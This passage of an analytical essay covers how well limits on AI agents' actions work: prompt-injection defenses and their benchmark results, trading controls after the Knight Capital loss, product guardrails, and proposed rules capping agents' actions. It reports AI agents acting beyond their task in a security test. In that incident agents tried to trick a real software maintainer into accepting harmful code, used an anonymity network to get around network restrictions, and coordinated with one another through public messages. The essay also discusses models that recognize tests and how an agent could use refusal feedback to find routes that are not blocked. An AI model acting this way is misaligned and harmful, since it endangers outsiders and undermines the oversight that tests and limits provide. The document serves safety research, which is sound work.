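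| Scenario | Known at the start | Decoys per real hypothesis | Time per test | Ordinary agent's time | Superintelligent agent's time | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots | 70% | 0 | 1 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8× |
| Disaster waiting to happen | 70% | 3 | 1 | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5× |
| Digital | 10% | 9 | 1 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6× |
| Digital, with authorizations | 10% | 9 | 1 | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8× |
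| Physical | 10% | 9 | 100 | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9× |
| Physical, with authorizations | 10% | 9 | 100 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5× |

A superintelligent agent's large advantage over an ordinary agent does not necessarily mean it makes fast progress. Between the top two scenarios, decoys raised that advantage from 1.8 to 7.5 times, almost entirely by slowing the ordinary agent down.

Slow tests held back even the agent that always made the best choice. It needed 902 time units in the physical scenario, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. Most of this gap comes from the simulation's setup, in which Luuk made each physical test take 100 times as long as a digital one. The simulation leaves out better instruments, which Luuk acknowledges could make later tests much faster.

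### Authorization as a delay that always holds

Requiring authorizations in the digital scenario cut the superintelligent agent's speed advantage over the ordinary agent from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The superintelligent agent took about five times as long with authorizations as without them, while the ordinary agent took only 1.6 times as long. Amdahl's law describes the same effect for human review. The authorizations added more time for the ordinary agent, 56 time units compared with 41 for the superintelligent one.

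The simulated approver never refuses a request, and agents of every intelligence level ended up with about the same score, so the authorizations delay outcomes but don't prevent any. Luuk models them as delays that "no amount of intelligence can bypass". The agent can't forge an approval, persuade an approver or get the same result by a route that needs no approval. The simulation therefore measures how much time people gain from a limit that agents can't bypass, but it can't test whether they could bypass a real one.

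The results also do not show that restricting control works better than restricting intelligence. In the digital scenario, authorizations raised the superintelligent agent's time from 10.5 to 51.5, but the ordinary agent took 90.3 even without authorizations. The difference is larger in the physical scenario, where the corresponding times are 1,846 and 8,753.

### Objections and replies

Luuk accepts that lower intelligence delays progress in every scenario, but argues that if takeoff is fast, people must restrict intelligence in advance because nobody could reduce a running system's intelligence in time. If takeoff is slow enough for people to intervene, they also have time to restrict control and knowledge. Luuk adds that a less intelligent system is less useful, and that someone else could build a more intelligent one.

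These points also apply to control. Developers could decide in advance to restrict a system, just as they could decide not to train a more intelligent one. A system with fewer permissions is also less useful, and Luuk acknowledges that commercial pressure favors broad permissions and weaker approval gates. For most developers, the authorizations in the simulation would be deliberate limits.

A more serious objection is that every sufficiently complex system has a flaw that leads to critical authority, and that a superintelligent agent will find it. Luuk agrees that control would then ultimately be futile, leaving only the agent's goals to rely on. But the agent also needs the information and the actions to exploit the flaw, and it has to finish before people respond. Luuk argues that whether it can do so depends on the particular system. This reply is reasonable, but the simulation can't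 help settle the question because it assumes the agent always fails.

Critics could also say that an AI might talk someone into giving it control. Luuk replies that one conversation wouldn't be enough if critical actions require several people and a check through a separate channel. Luuk concedes that purely digital attacks could escalate quickly, because trial and error is fast, and recommends physical keys and approval by more than one person against them.

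Luuk disputes that a superintelligent system could learn what it needs by reasoning alone, pointing out that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but detected it only in 2012. Even if reasoning were enough, the system would still need control to use what it had worked out. Running many experiments at once wouldn't necessarily help either, because some depend on the results of others, and a large program itself requires permissions and resources.

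### Limits on agents that read untrusted text

Experiments on language-model agents test real software limits, mostly as defenses against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in something the agent reads. For example, an agent asked to pay a bill might find altered payment details in it and send the money to a thief. Many of these experiments use AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, travel and office tasks. It measures how many of the user's tasks the agent completes and how many attacks succeed.

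*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) assumes that outsiders will sometimes fool the model. It proposes restricting agents so that once they have read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger a consequential action, and it describes six ways to build agents on this principle.

In the action-selector pattern, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. A customer-service agent might fetch a link to the customer's last order or open the password settings, but do little else. In the less restrictive plan-then-execute pattern, the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. A hostile calendar entry can still alter the text of the email, but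 it can't change the recipient or add another step.

The map-reduce pattern gives each document to a separate model that can return only a simple answer. If the question is whether a file is an invoice, a hostile file can at most be wrongly counted as one. In the dual-LLM pattern, the model that uses tools never sees untrusted text, which is read by a second model without tools. The code-then-execute pattern extends this by having the agent write a whole program for the task. Context minimization removes the user's words before the agent replies, so a customer can't talk a sales agent into a discount.

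Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate these patterns with ten case studies, from email assistants to medical chatbots. All six patterns deliberately prevent the agent from carrying out arbitrary tasks. The group doubts that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the code-then-execute pattern. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, a privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A separate interpreter runs the program and calls the tools, and a quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text. The interpreter labels every value with its source and who may read it, and checks these labels against a policy before each tool call. This can prevent an attack that leaves the plan unchanged but replaces the address to which the agent sends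 a confidential file.

### Permissions that change during a task

An agent may not know which tools it needs until it has started work. Suppose a user asks it to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first it needs only to find the email, but the list might then require it to summarize other messages and post the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service.

Progent, from Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, adjusts the agent's permissions as it works. A language model writes an initial policy from the user's request, specifying the allowed tools and arguments, and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Ordinary software blocks every call that the current policy doesn't allow. Another program checks each proposed policy P′ against the current policy P. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the change takes effect automatically only if

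A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

This means the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. Any other change needs approval, so the action space can't grow without it. In the example, adding permission to post on Slack would need approval, but later restricting messages to Alice would not.

In their main tests, Shi and colleagues approved every change automatically, to imitate a careless user. With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent cut the success rate of attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

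The rule about expanding permissions didn't contribute to these results, because the approver accepted everything. The protection came from the policies the language model wrote. Even a fixed initial policy cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a security-conscious person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the policy changes were expansions, so the approver would have to step in fairly rarely.

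### Keeping the final step away from the agent

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) assumes that attackers may control the whole agent. In one example, an agent emails an invoice to a manager for approval. The agent sees a short summary and a reference number, while a separate store keeps the invoice. To send the invoice, the agent proposes a complete request, and a policy program approves or rejects that exact request. Only another program, the executor, can send the email. If the agent changes the recipient after the request is approved, the executor won't send it.

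Ma and Schmid compared SecureClaw with adapted versions of Progent and CaMeL on the same AgentDojo tasks, using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

| System | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 70.1% | 47.2% | 31.5% |
| Progent | 60.8% | 53.6% | 3.8% |
| CaMeL | 29.9% | 31.0% | 0% |
| SecureClaw | 60.8% | 56.6% | 0.6% |

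CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as the unprotected agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) had described it as stopping nearly all AgentDojo attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks. The adaptation or the small model may explain part of the difference.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that CaMeL will hinder agents less as models get better at planning and writing code. The evidence is mixed. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with five models. It reduced task completion by 40 percentage points with GPT-4o-mini and by 25 with the newer GPT-5.4-mini, but by 51 with DeepSeek-v4-Flash, which completed the most tasks when unprotected.

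### Attacks that adapt, and tasks that leave more open

Most benchmarks use the same hidden instructions every time, so a defense can score well by recognizing their wording. In AutoDojo, a language model rewrites the instructions over six rounds, and its only feedback is how often each version worked. PIGuard, a filter that removes suspicious text, stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the rewritten attacks succeeded. CaMeL restricts where a tool's arguments may come from, whatever the text says, so rewording an instruction doesn't help much. No more than 1.8% of the rewritten attacks succeeded against it with any of the five models.

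How many tasks a restricted agent completes depends heavily on how much the user specifies. In tests by Ma and colleagues, Progent reduced task completion on AgentDojo by 3.5 to 10.6 percentage points. They also used tasks from *AgentDyn* (2026), a more open-ended benchmark designed mainly to test whether defenses leave agents useful. On these tasks, completion with GPT-4o-mini fell from 46.7% without a defense to 6.7% with Progent, and completion with Gemini-2.5-Flash fell from 36.7% to 1.7%. A policy based on the user's request can easily leave out actions that the agent later turns out to need.

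ROPE, a 2026 system from some of the same researchers, did much better on the open-ended tasks. It allows a sensitive argument, such as a payment's recipient, only if it can trace the value to the user. Agents with ROPE completed 43.3% of the tasks with GPT-4o-mini and 25.0% with Gemini-2.5-Flash, and at most 2.9% of attacks succeeded.

Simpler limits can also work well. In a test reported in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), a language model chose the tools available for each AgentDojo task before the agent started. This cut the attack success rate from 45.7% to 6.5% without reducing task completion. But *NOMOS* (2026) found that a similar filter lowered completion from 79.2% to 58.3% because it removed tools that the tasks needed. With that filter, 11.8% of attacks still succeeded. The paper's own system, which turns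 written policies into checks on each tool call, stopped every attack and lowered completion by 8.3 percentage points.

### When the protection is worth its price

Whether a developer would adopt such a limit unprompted depends on how often attacks occur and how much damage they do. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tasks and meets an attack in 100 of them. At the rates Ma and Schmid measured, SecureClaw would complete about 910 fewer tasks than an unprotected agent and prevent about 31 successful attacks. The developer would benefit from using it if a successful attack does more damage than about 30 completed tasks are worth. For CaMeL, the threshold is about 127 tasks.

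A stolen payment could easily cost a bank more than 30 routine tasks are worth, so the bank might adopt SecureClaw without outside pressure. A company whose agent sorts photographs might not adopt it without that pressure.

The commercial case for enforced limits also gets weaker as models learn to resist prompt injection. In AutoDojo, only 1.8% of the rewritten attacks succeeded against an unprotected Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL reduced this to 0.5%, but lowered task completion from 70.2% to 40.4%. A developer worried only about prompt injection would have little reason to accept that loss. But a model's trained resistance to outsiders' instructions doesn't restrict what it could do in pursuit of its own aims, so a developer who dropped the enforced limit would also lose whatever protection it gave against such actions.

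### Outsiders' instructions and a system's own aims

Shi and colleagues assume a well-meaning user and an attacker who can alter what the agent reads but not the agent itself. Under these conditions, the benchmarks can show how much a limit reduces the agent's usefulness and how well it protects against outsiders' instructions, but not whether it would restrain an agent that looks for a way around it.

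How much protection would remain if the agent itself had harmful aims depends partly on which components the designers trust. CaMeL keeps hostile text away from the model that plans the task. If that model had harmful aims, it could write a harmful program without hostile text, and only the checks on tool calls could stop it. Progent relies on a language model to write the permissions, and a model that shared the agent's aims could make the initial policy too broad. SecureClaw would protect best because it treats the agent as untrusted. But it works only if every tool that affects the outside world goes through the executor, and it can't prevent harm that the policy allows.

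After a refusal, Progent sends the agent the message "Please try other tools or arguments", which helps an agent that is trying to do what the user wants. SecureClaw suggests safe alternatives, such as saving a draft, and in a sample of 50 tasks these suggestions raised completion from 70% to 86%. An agent with a forbidden goal could use the same feedback to learn which ways of pursuing that goal are not blocked.

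Some tests come closer to this situation. Ma and Schmid wrote 25 hostile scenarios in which the agent forged approvals, reused old ones or changed requests, and SecureClaw blocked them all. *Bounded Agents* (2026) simulated a fully compromised model by inserting a harmful tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. But in both cases people chose the attacks in advance, whereas a capable system could adjust its plan after each refusal.

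The successful attacks suggest where a capable system might look for gaps in its limits. All four successful attacks on SecureClaw used actions that the policy allowed, but on the wrong target. Most of the failures that *Bounded Agents* analyzes (14 cases, or 78%) involved a harmful action of the same type as the user's task. Tighter rules about targets would block some of these.

Testing against recorded behavior misses this kind of search. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* uses records of earlier runs to estimate the effect of the limits it proposes, and warns that an agent might find a way around a block. Nothing stopped the agent in those earlier runs, so the records don't show what it would have tried after a refusal.

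## What developers of deployed systems restrict, and what they relax

Researchers choose the limits in their experiments, but a company that runs or sells a system has to decide which limits are worth having. Trading firms faced this decision well before AI agents existed.

### Limits on automated trading

One practitioner in high-frequency trading, where software buys and sells within fractions of a second, says the industry's systems are among the most autonomous AI in use. They aren't very sophisticated, and firms tightly constrain the actions they can take. The practitioner is optimistic that similar constraints would make other AI systems much safer. But trading may be a special case, because narrow systems can do the whole job and many of the dangers are easy to express in dollars or shares. It would be much harder to write good constraints for an AI that manages people.

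A trading firm loses its own money when its software goes wrong, so it has a reason to adopt some limits itself, but US regulators made some limits mandatory. In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which covers brokers and dealers with market access. They must have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, before the orders reach the market. Each firm must also review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. The first requirements took effect in July 2011.

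About a year later, on August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, which handled roughly 10% of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of the router's eight servers. The old code on that server no longer kept track of how many shares it had already traded, so it kept sending orders and turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

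Knight did have limits, but none of them stopped the router:

| Knight's limit | Why it didn't stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Checks for erroneous orders in several systems | They came before the router, which created the errors |
| A cap on how far an order's price could be from the market price | It didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened |
| A $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up | No software linked it to the sending of orders |
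| A program that displayed the firm's positions | It sent no alerts, didn't show the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy |
| Automatic shutdown at preset profit-and-loss limits | It covered only certain strategies of one trading group |

The $2 million limit would probably have been enough if software had enforced it. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop would have halted the router almost at once. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them.

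Knight probably set some of its limits without being required to. The firm began checking its compliance before the rule took effect, and the check consisted largely of listing controls it already had. Nobody considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

Knight also left out a limit that would have saved far more money than it cost. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the new code could have prevented the accident. Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not broadly consider whether others could send erroneous orders. Knight had greatly underestimated the losses it could suffer. A developer can therefore fail to impose a limit that is in its own interest, even when it would bear most of the loss.

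Some people outside the firm also got worse prices than they otherwise would have, because 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, according to NYU's database of such cases. That was less than 3% of what the accident had already cost the firm.

An automatic cap on Knight's total position would have constrained the router, because the router had no goal that could lead it to look for a way around the cap. Developers of AI agents can't assume an agent has no such goal, and they also have to limit actions that are harder to measure than a position in shares.

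### What OpenAI recommended in 2023

In 2023, when GPT-4 could carry out only a limited range of real-world tasks, Shavit and colleagues recommended matching the strictness of a limit to what could go wrong. They suggested banning some actions, requiring approval for large, irreversible ones, and giving users a record of what the agent had done. With a record, users could check many more actions without slowing the agent much. But actions that people review only afterwards should be easier to undo than those that need approval.

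In one example, a user outside Japan asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and discovers too late that it has bought an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer could have made the model more reliable. The company that deployed the agent could have required approval for its actions, and the user could have refused to let it buy anything. The airline could also have required a person's consent for each purchase. Limits on an agent can therefore come from the people and companies it deals with, as well as from its own software.

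Shavit and colleagues acknowledged that monitoring is also expensive. Having a second copy of the model check everything the agent writes could double the running cost, or more than double it if the monitor reasons at length. A smaller monitor would be cheaper but might miss misbehavior by a more capable agent. They warned that companies in competitive markets might cut back on monitoring to undercut each other.

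Part of their case for approval gates was that nobody could yet test agents well. That reason weakens as developers gather evidence that an agent is reliable, so a company that followed all of this advice in 2023 might still have removed many of its gates by 2026.

### What thirty products document

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it did little more than answer in text. Developers would have left tools out anyway while models used them badly, and they dropped this limit as agents became useful, much as Gwern had predicted. By the end of 2025, ChatGPT Agent could use websites on a person's behalf, and other products could run commands or operate a whole computer.

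Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood on December 31, 2025, in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They started with 95 candidates and kept general-purpose products that could reliably make at least three tool calls on their own and that either attracted wide public interest or came from a major company. Twelve were chat products with tools, five controlled a browser or device, and 13 automated office work. Seven researchers recorded 45 facts about each product from public information, without testing how the products behaved, and at least one other person reviewed every entry. The researchers asked the companies for corrections, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

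| What public information describes | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A sandbox or virtual machine that isolates it | 9 |
| Limits on the permissions and actions of its tools (consumer products) | 8 |
| Defenses against prompt injection (consumer products) | 7 |
| A mode for watching critical actions as they happen | 5 |
| Approval only for high-risk steps, such as logging in or paying (browser agents) | 4 |
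| Approval for sensitive operations, such as editing files and running commands (command-line agents) | 3 |
| No guardrails of any kind | 9 |

The table is better evidence of what companies think is worth telling customers than of what their agents can reach. More than nine of these products could have sandboxes, since a company may isolate its agent without saying so, and a documented sandbox can still have a security hole.

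Developers kept approval gates mainly where a mistake would be expensive or hard to undo, which is close to what Shavit and colleagues had recommended. ChatGPT Agent, for instance, needs the user's approval at a checkout, and its command line runs in a sandbox with limited network access. Other developers relaxed more of these restrictions. Perplexity's Comet browser acts on its own once the user has made a request, and Staufer and colleagues found no documented sandbox for it. In 2025, security researchers found several ways for outsiders to hijack Comet, including by hiding instructions in web pages.

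In office products, people have largely moved from approving actions to deciding in advance which events start the agent, which tools it can use and what guardrails, if any, it has. Six of the 30 agents can then respond to an event such as a new email without anyone's involvement. HubSpot's Breeze agents require approval by default, but they can work without it when they start automatically. Their tools mostly reach the customer's own databases, which limits the damage they can do elsewhere. Developers would probably have set that limit anyway, since software for managing customer records has little need for anything else.

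### Who approves an agent's actions

Users relax limits too. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can edit files and run commands, and users can let it do so without asking for approval each time. In Anthropic's study of how people use the agent, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. By the time users had run about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%, according to a summary by the software company Cosmic. Experienced users tended to watch the agent and step in when necessary instead of approving each action.

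These figures describe one product, used mostly by people who write software and can often undo a bad change. They also don't prove that experience makes people more trusting, since people who are comfortable with automation from the start may be more likely to reach 750 sessions.

Anthropic argues that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That estimate measures ability, but whether it is safe to remove an approval gate depends more on what happens when the model fails and whether anyone notices in time.

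In August 2026 Anthropic went further and made an automated check of the agent's actions the default in Claude Code on most individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. In October the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps, on the grounds that agents could work longer on their own and that, in the company's tests, the check caught more dangerous commands than people did.

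The approval gate remains, but a program now approves actions instead of a person. Willison agrees that this is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, because people stop paying attention, but notes that auto mode would still not have prevented the action in 11% of cases.

For ordinary accidents, the change could make the limit both stronger and less disruptive. Developers who would otherwise have to impose the limit deliberately might well adopt it unprompted, since customers get their work done faster. But the limit may not stop an agent with a harmful aim, because Claude looks for another route when the check blocks an action. Suppose a check catches 89% of harmful actions and an agent tries five different ones. If the check's mistakes are independent, there is a 44% chance that at least one gets through.

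### When agents meet other companies' agents

A company can impose these limits only on its own agents. In August 2026 the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization, published *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues), a framework for agents that deal with each other. It divides deployments by how much governance the agents share. In the simplest case, one organization governs every agent and can change any of them. In a shared marketplace, several organizations agree on rules, but none can single-handedly enforce a limit on another's agent. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents.

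Reid and colleagues consider two ways a company might deploy an agent on the open internet. It can tightly restrict the agent's operating scope, which makes the agent less general but gives the company more control, or it can deploy a general-purpose agent and depend partly on rules and infrastructure that it doesn't control. Businesses already choose the first option in much office automation. Staufer and colleagues found that office agents tend to have a narrower range of actions than other agents, and that eight of the 13 act by updating customer records through fixed connections.

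A company that prevents its purchasing agent from transferring money would also have to limit the agent's requests, because the agent might ask a supplier's agent to start the transfer.

### An open connection and an instruction

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, learned how much it had been relying on models to restrain themselves. It was testing seven models on computer-security challenges, in which an agent has to find protected data in a simulated network. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organizations unconnected to the test, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those runs were among the 43 that used Claude Mythos 5. The tenth used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos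 5 tried to trick the maintainer of a public software project into accepting harmful code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately left internet access on to let the agents download tools, so they didn't have to break out of anything. It had also switched off misuse filters to measure the models' full capabilities. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction.

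An approval gate that belonged to someone else, much like the airline's in OpenAI's example, stopped the worst attempt. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people's vigilance. Some limits outside AISI's control failed. The agent used an anonymity network to get around certain network restrictions on GitHub, the website that hosts the project, and this set off the alarm that led AISI to the incident.

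The agents also found ways to help each other. Each agent ran on an isolated machine, but they could all reach the same public website. One left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested whether the model would have stopped if it had known that its target was real (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They replayed the incident at AISI with simulated tools. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The group took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. Then they let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns.

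Even with all 16 additions, the model attacked in every sample. Yet when asked directly, it usually correctly answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task, and about four additions were enough to get this answer more than half the time. Its answers were therefore a poor guide to what it would do with tools.

An explicit instruction worked much better than information. When the summary also contained a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, and an instruction in the user's own request might work better than one in a summary. But at the experiment's rate of 12%, there would be a 72% chance of at least one attack in ten such situations.

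An enforced limit on the connection would have applied whatever the model concluded about its target, but it would have needed careful design. Software can allow downloads only from a list of approved websites. GitHub both supplies tools and accepts contributions, so including it on that list would have left the same route open. The limit would have had to let agents read from GitHub without writing to it.

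AISI paused its riskiest security tests after the incident. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring of each test, and resumed most of its testing. AISI chose these limits even though they delayed its work and risked making the tests less realistic. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) sets the standard for these limits, which is that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

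### Limits that nobody has tested

No agent in the AISI incident tried to break out of its sandbox or attack the institute's own systems. That is reassuring about the agents' behavior, but it is no evidence that the sandbox would have held, because in ordinary use an untested limit leaves the same record as one that works.

A limit that developers think they have imposed may be missing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but they had misconfigured the environment and left it connected. Anthropic discovered three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from a January test, only in August, and nothing had alerted it to the missing barrier before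 then.

Even a direct test can be hard to interpret, because a model may hold back for reasons unrelated to the limit. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges and measured how often each tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider. They then examined the written reasoning from the runs in which the model didn't go through with it.

| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason given for not going ahead |
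|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be impractical, so it might have gone further if the obstacles had been smaller. Opus 5.5 mostly rejected the attack as out of scope or harmful, so its score is weak evidence of whether the obstacles would have stopped a model that attempted the attack.

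Newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct than Mythos 5, which considered this in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better behavior and how much from recognizing the test. GPT-6 Astra had the opposite problem, because it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated and might have behaved differently with real ones.

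To find out whether a limit constrains a system, a developer can record every action the limit blocks, which at least shows that something has tried to cross it. The developer can also have people or other models attack the limit, but kinds of attack the testers didn't think of might still succeed.

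## Rules proposed to force limits on action

Developers can leave out a limit, or skip the tests that would show whether it works, unless they are required to include them. Since 2025, researchers and legislators have proposed rules that would impose such requirements. People rarely campaign for a law that requires what every company already does, so a proposed rule is evidence that its supporters think at least some developers won't adopt the limit, or won't keep it, voluntarily. The supporters may be wrong about that, and their view of developers doesn't show whether the limit would constrain a capable system. Even a rule in force doesn't guarantee that a limit will work, since the SEC's rule on trading controls didn't prevent Knight's losses.

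### Counting an agent's actions

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes a cap on how many actions an agent may take in a row before a person steps in. Osogami, a researcher at IBM, is concerned with human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes, and thinks existing rules rely on the wrong measure. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. But agents now get much of their ability from computation they do while working, which a training threshold doesn't include. That computation is also hard to count, because an agent can store the result of one long calculation and reuse it in another.

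Safety researchers often judge an action by the state of the world in which the agent takes it, as with the shield for the hot-water tank. Osogami argues that this approach can't work for extinction, because nobody knows which features of the world to watch, and nobody could observe them all. Actions are easier to record, because people design the action space and the agent's software handles every action.

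In a Markov decision process, the chance of ending up in a particular state depends on the starting state s₀ and on the actions that follow it. Osogami leaves out s₀ and asks whether the sequence

(a₀, a₁, …, a_{T−1})

would be safe from any starting state that people would normally encounter without the agent.

Developers can keep plainly dangerous actions, such as launching a nuclear weapon, out of the action space. The remaining actions should be harmless if the agent takes them one at a time in normal circumstances. But actions also change the circumstances. Deleting either a set of files or its backups is harmless while the other exists, but an agent that deletes both destroys the data. Osogami thinks a few actions together still carry little risk of catastrophe, but nobody can be confident of that for thousands or millions of actions that an agent has chosen to work together. An agent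 acting at random would be unlikely to hit on a dangerous sequence, but one that searches for the best way to reach a goal might select such a sequence, because gaining control of its surroundings often helps it reach the goal.

Under the simplest version of the rule, agents may take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. Experience with T actions could then justify allowing T + 1.

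This reasoning has weak points. With only ten possible actions there are a billion sequences of nine, so testers can try only a sample. Danger also doesn't have to grow smoothly with length. If a safe has a six-digit code, no sequence of five key presses opens it, and only one of the million sequences of six does. Testers who tried 1,000 of these at random would have a 0.1% chance of finding it, but an agent looking for the code wouldn't choose at random. Osogami accepts that length is not a direct measure of risk, and argues only that the set of dangerous sequences grows with length. Osogami also warns that agents may recognize tests and behave well until deployment, which would make a clean record at T − 1 less reassuring.

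The cap rules out only outcomes that take more than T actions to reach. On the five-by-five grid, the agent that can't move diagonally would be unable to reach 12 squares under a cap of two actions, but could reach every square under a cap of four.

### What counts as one action

Osogami suggests counting an agent's calls to other software and its interactions with people or machines, while ignoring steps with almost no outside effect, such as generating a token. But a single call can do a great deal. If an agent writes a program to send 10,000 emails and then runs the program, a count of tool calls rises by only two. Osogami answers that an agent isn't ready for deployment if its range of possible actions is too open-ended for anyone to ensure that single actions are safe. Applied strictly, this standard would rule out coding agents that can run any command, which are among the most useful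 agents on sale.

The developer would propose both the list of actions and the method of counting them. Osogami expects developers to define these so that their agents can do useful work. That gives developers a reason to bundle many operations into one action, so a regulator would have to check which operations each listed action includes.

Many short sequences can also add up to a long one. A hundred agents with a cap of 50 actions each could take 5,000 between them if each continued where another had stopped. Osogami would join their actions into one graph and cap its size. A central controller could keep the count, and agents without one could report their actions to each other. Osogami has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance. The AISI tests came close to this case when later agents used what an earlier one had left on a public website.

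A single agent could also continue past its cap, since Osogami would let it consult a person and go on under careful supervision. With a cap of 50 actions, a job of 10,000 actions would stop 199 times, and the person might soon approve each continuation without much thought.

To get an agent approved, its developer would give a regulator a description of the action space, the proposed cap, and evidence that action sequences shorter than the cap are safe. Osogami suggests that the agent's objective could include counting its own actions and shutting itself down at the cap. That would not enforce the cap, because it would fail if training had given the agent some other aim. A counter in the separate software that carries out tool calls would enforce the cap and be simple to build. Osogami leaves open how to make agents stop reliably, and relies on legal penalties for developers who evade the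 rule. The limit is deliberate, since Osogami intends it to slow the growth of autonomy.

### Ceilings on agency

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring an AI system's agency and setting legal limits on it. They treat agency as separate from intelligence and divide it into three dimensions. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks, regardless of what each one requires. Independent operation is how far it proceeds without asking people for guidance. Goal persistence is how doggedly it pursues a goal, changing its strategy when blocked. For example, two agents with the same tools and the same cap can behave very differently if one gives up when a call fails and the other looks for another route.

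Boddy and Joseph would take the measurements inside the model, using linear probes. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, trained to indicate how strongly some feature is present. They borrow the method from Chen and colleagues, who in 2024 built a dashboard that let users see and change what a chatbot had inferred about their age, gender, education and social status.

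For each dimension d, someone would set a target between −1 and 1, like the position of a slider. Software would then shift the numbers h in a chosen layer ℓ along a direction v associated with that dimension:

h_ℓ ← h_ℓ + α_d v_{d,ℓ}

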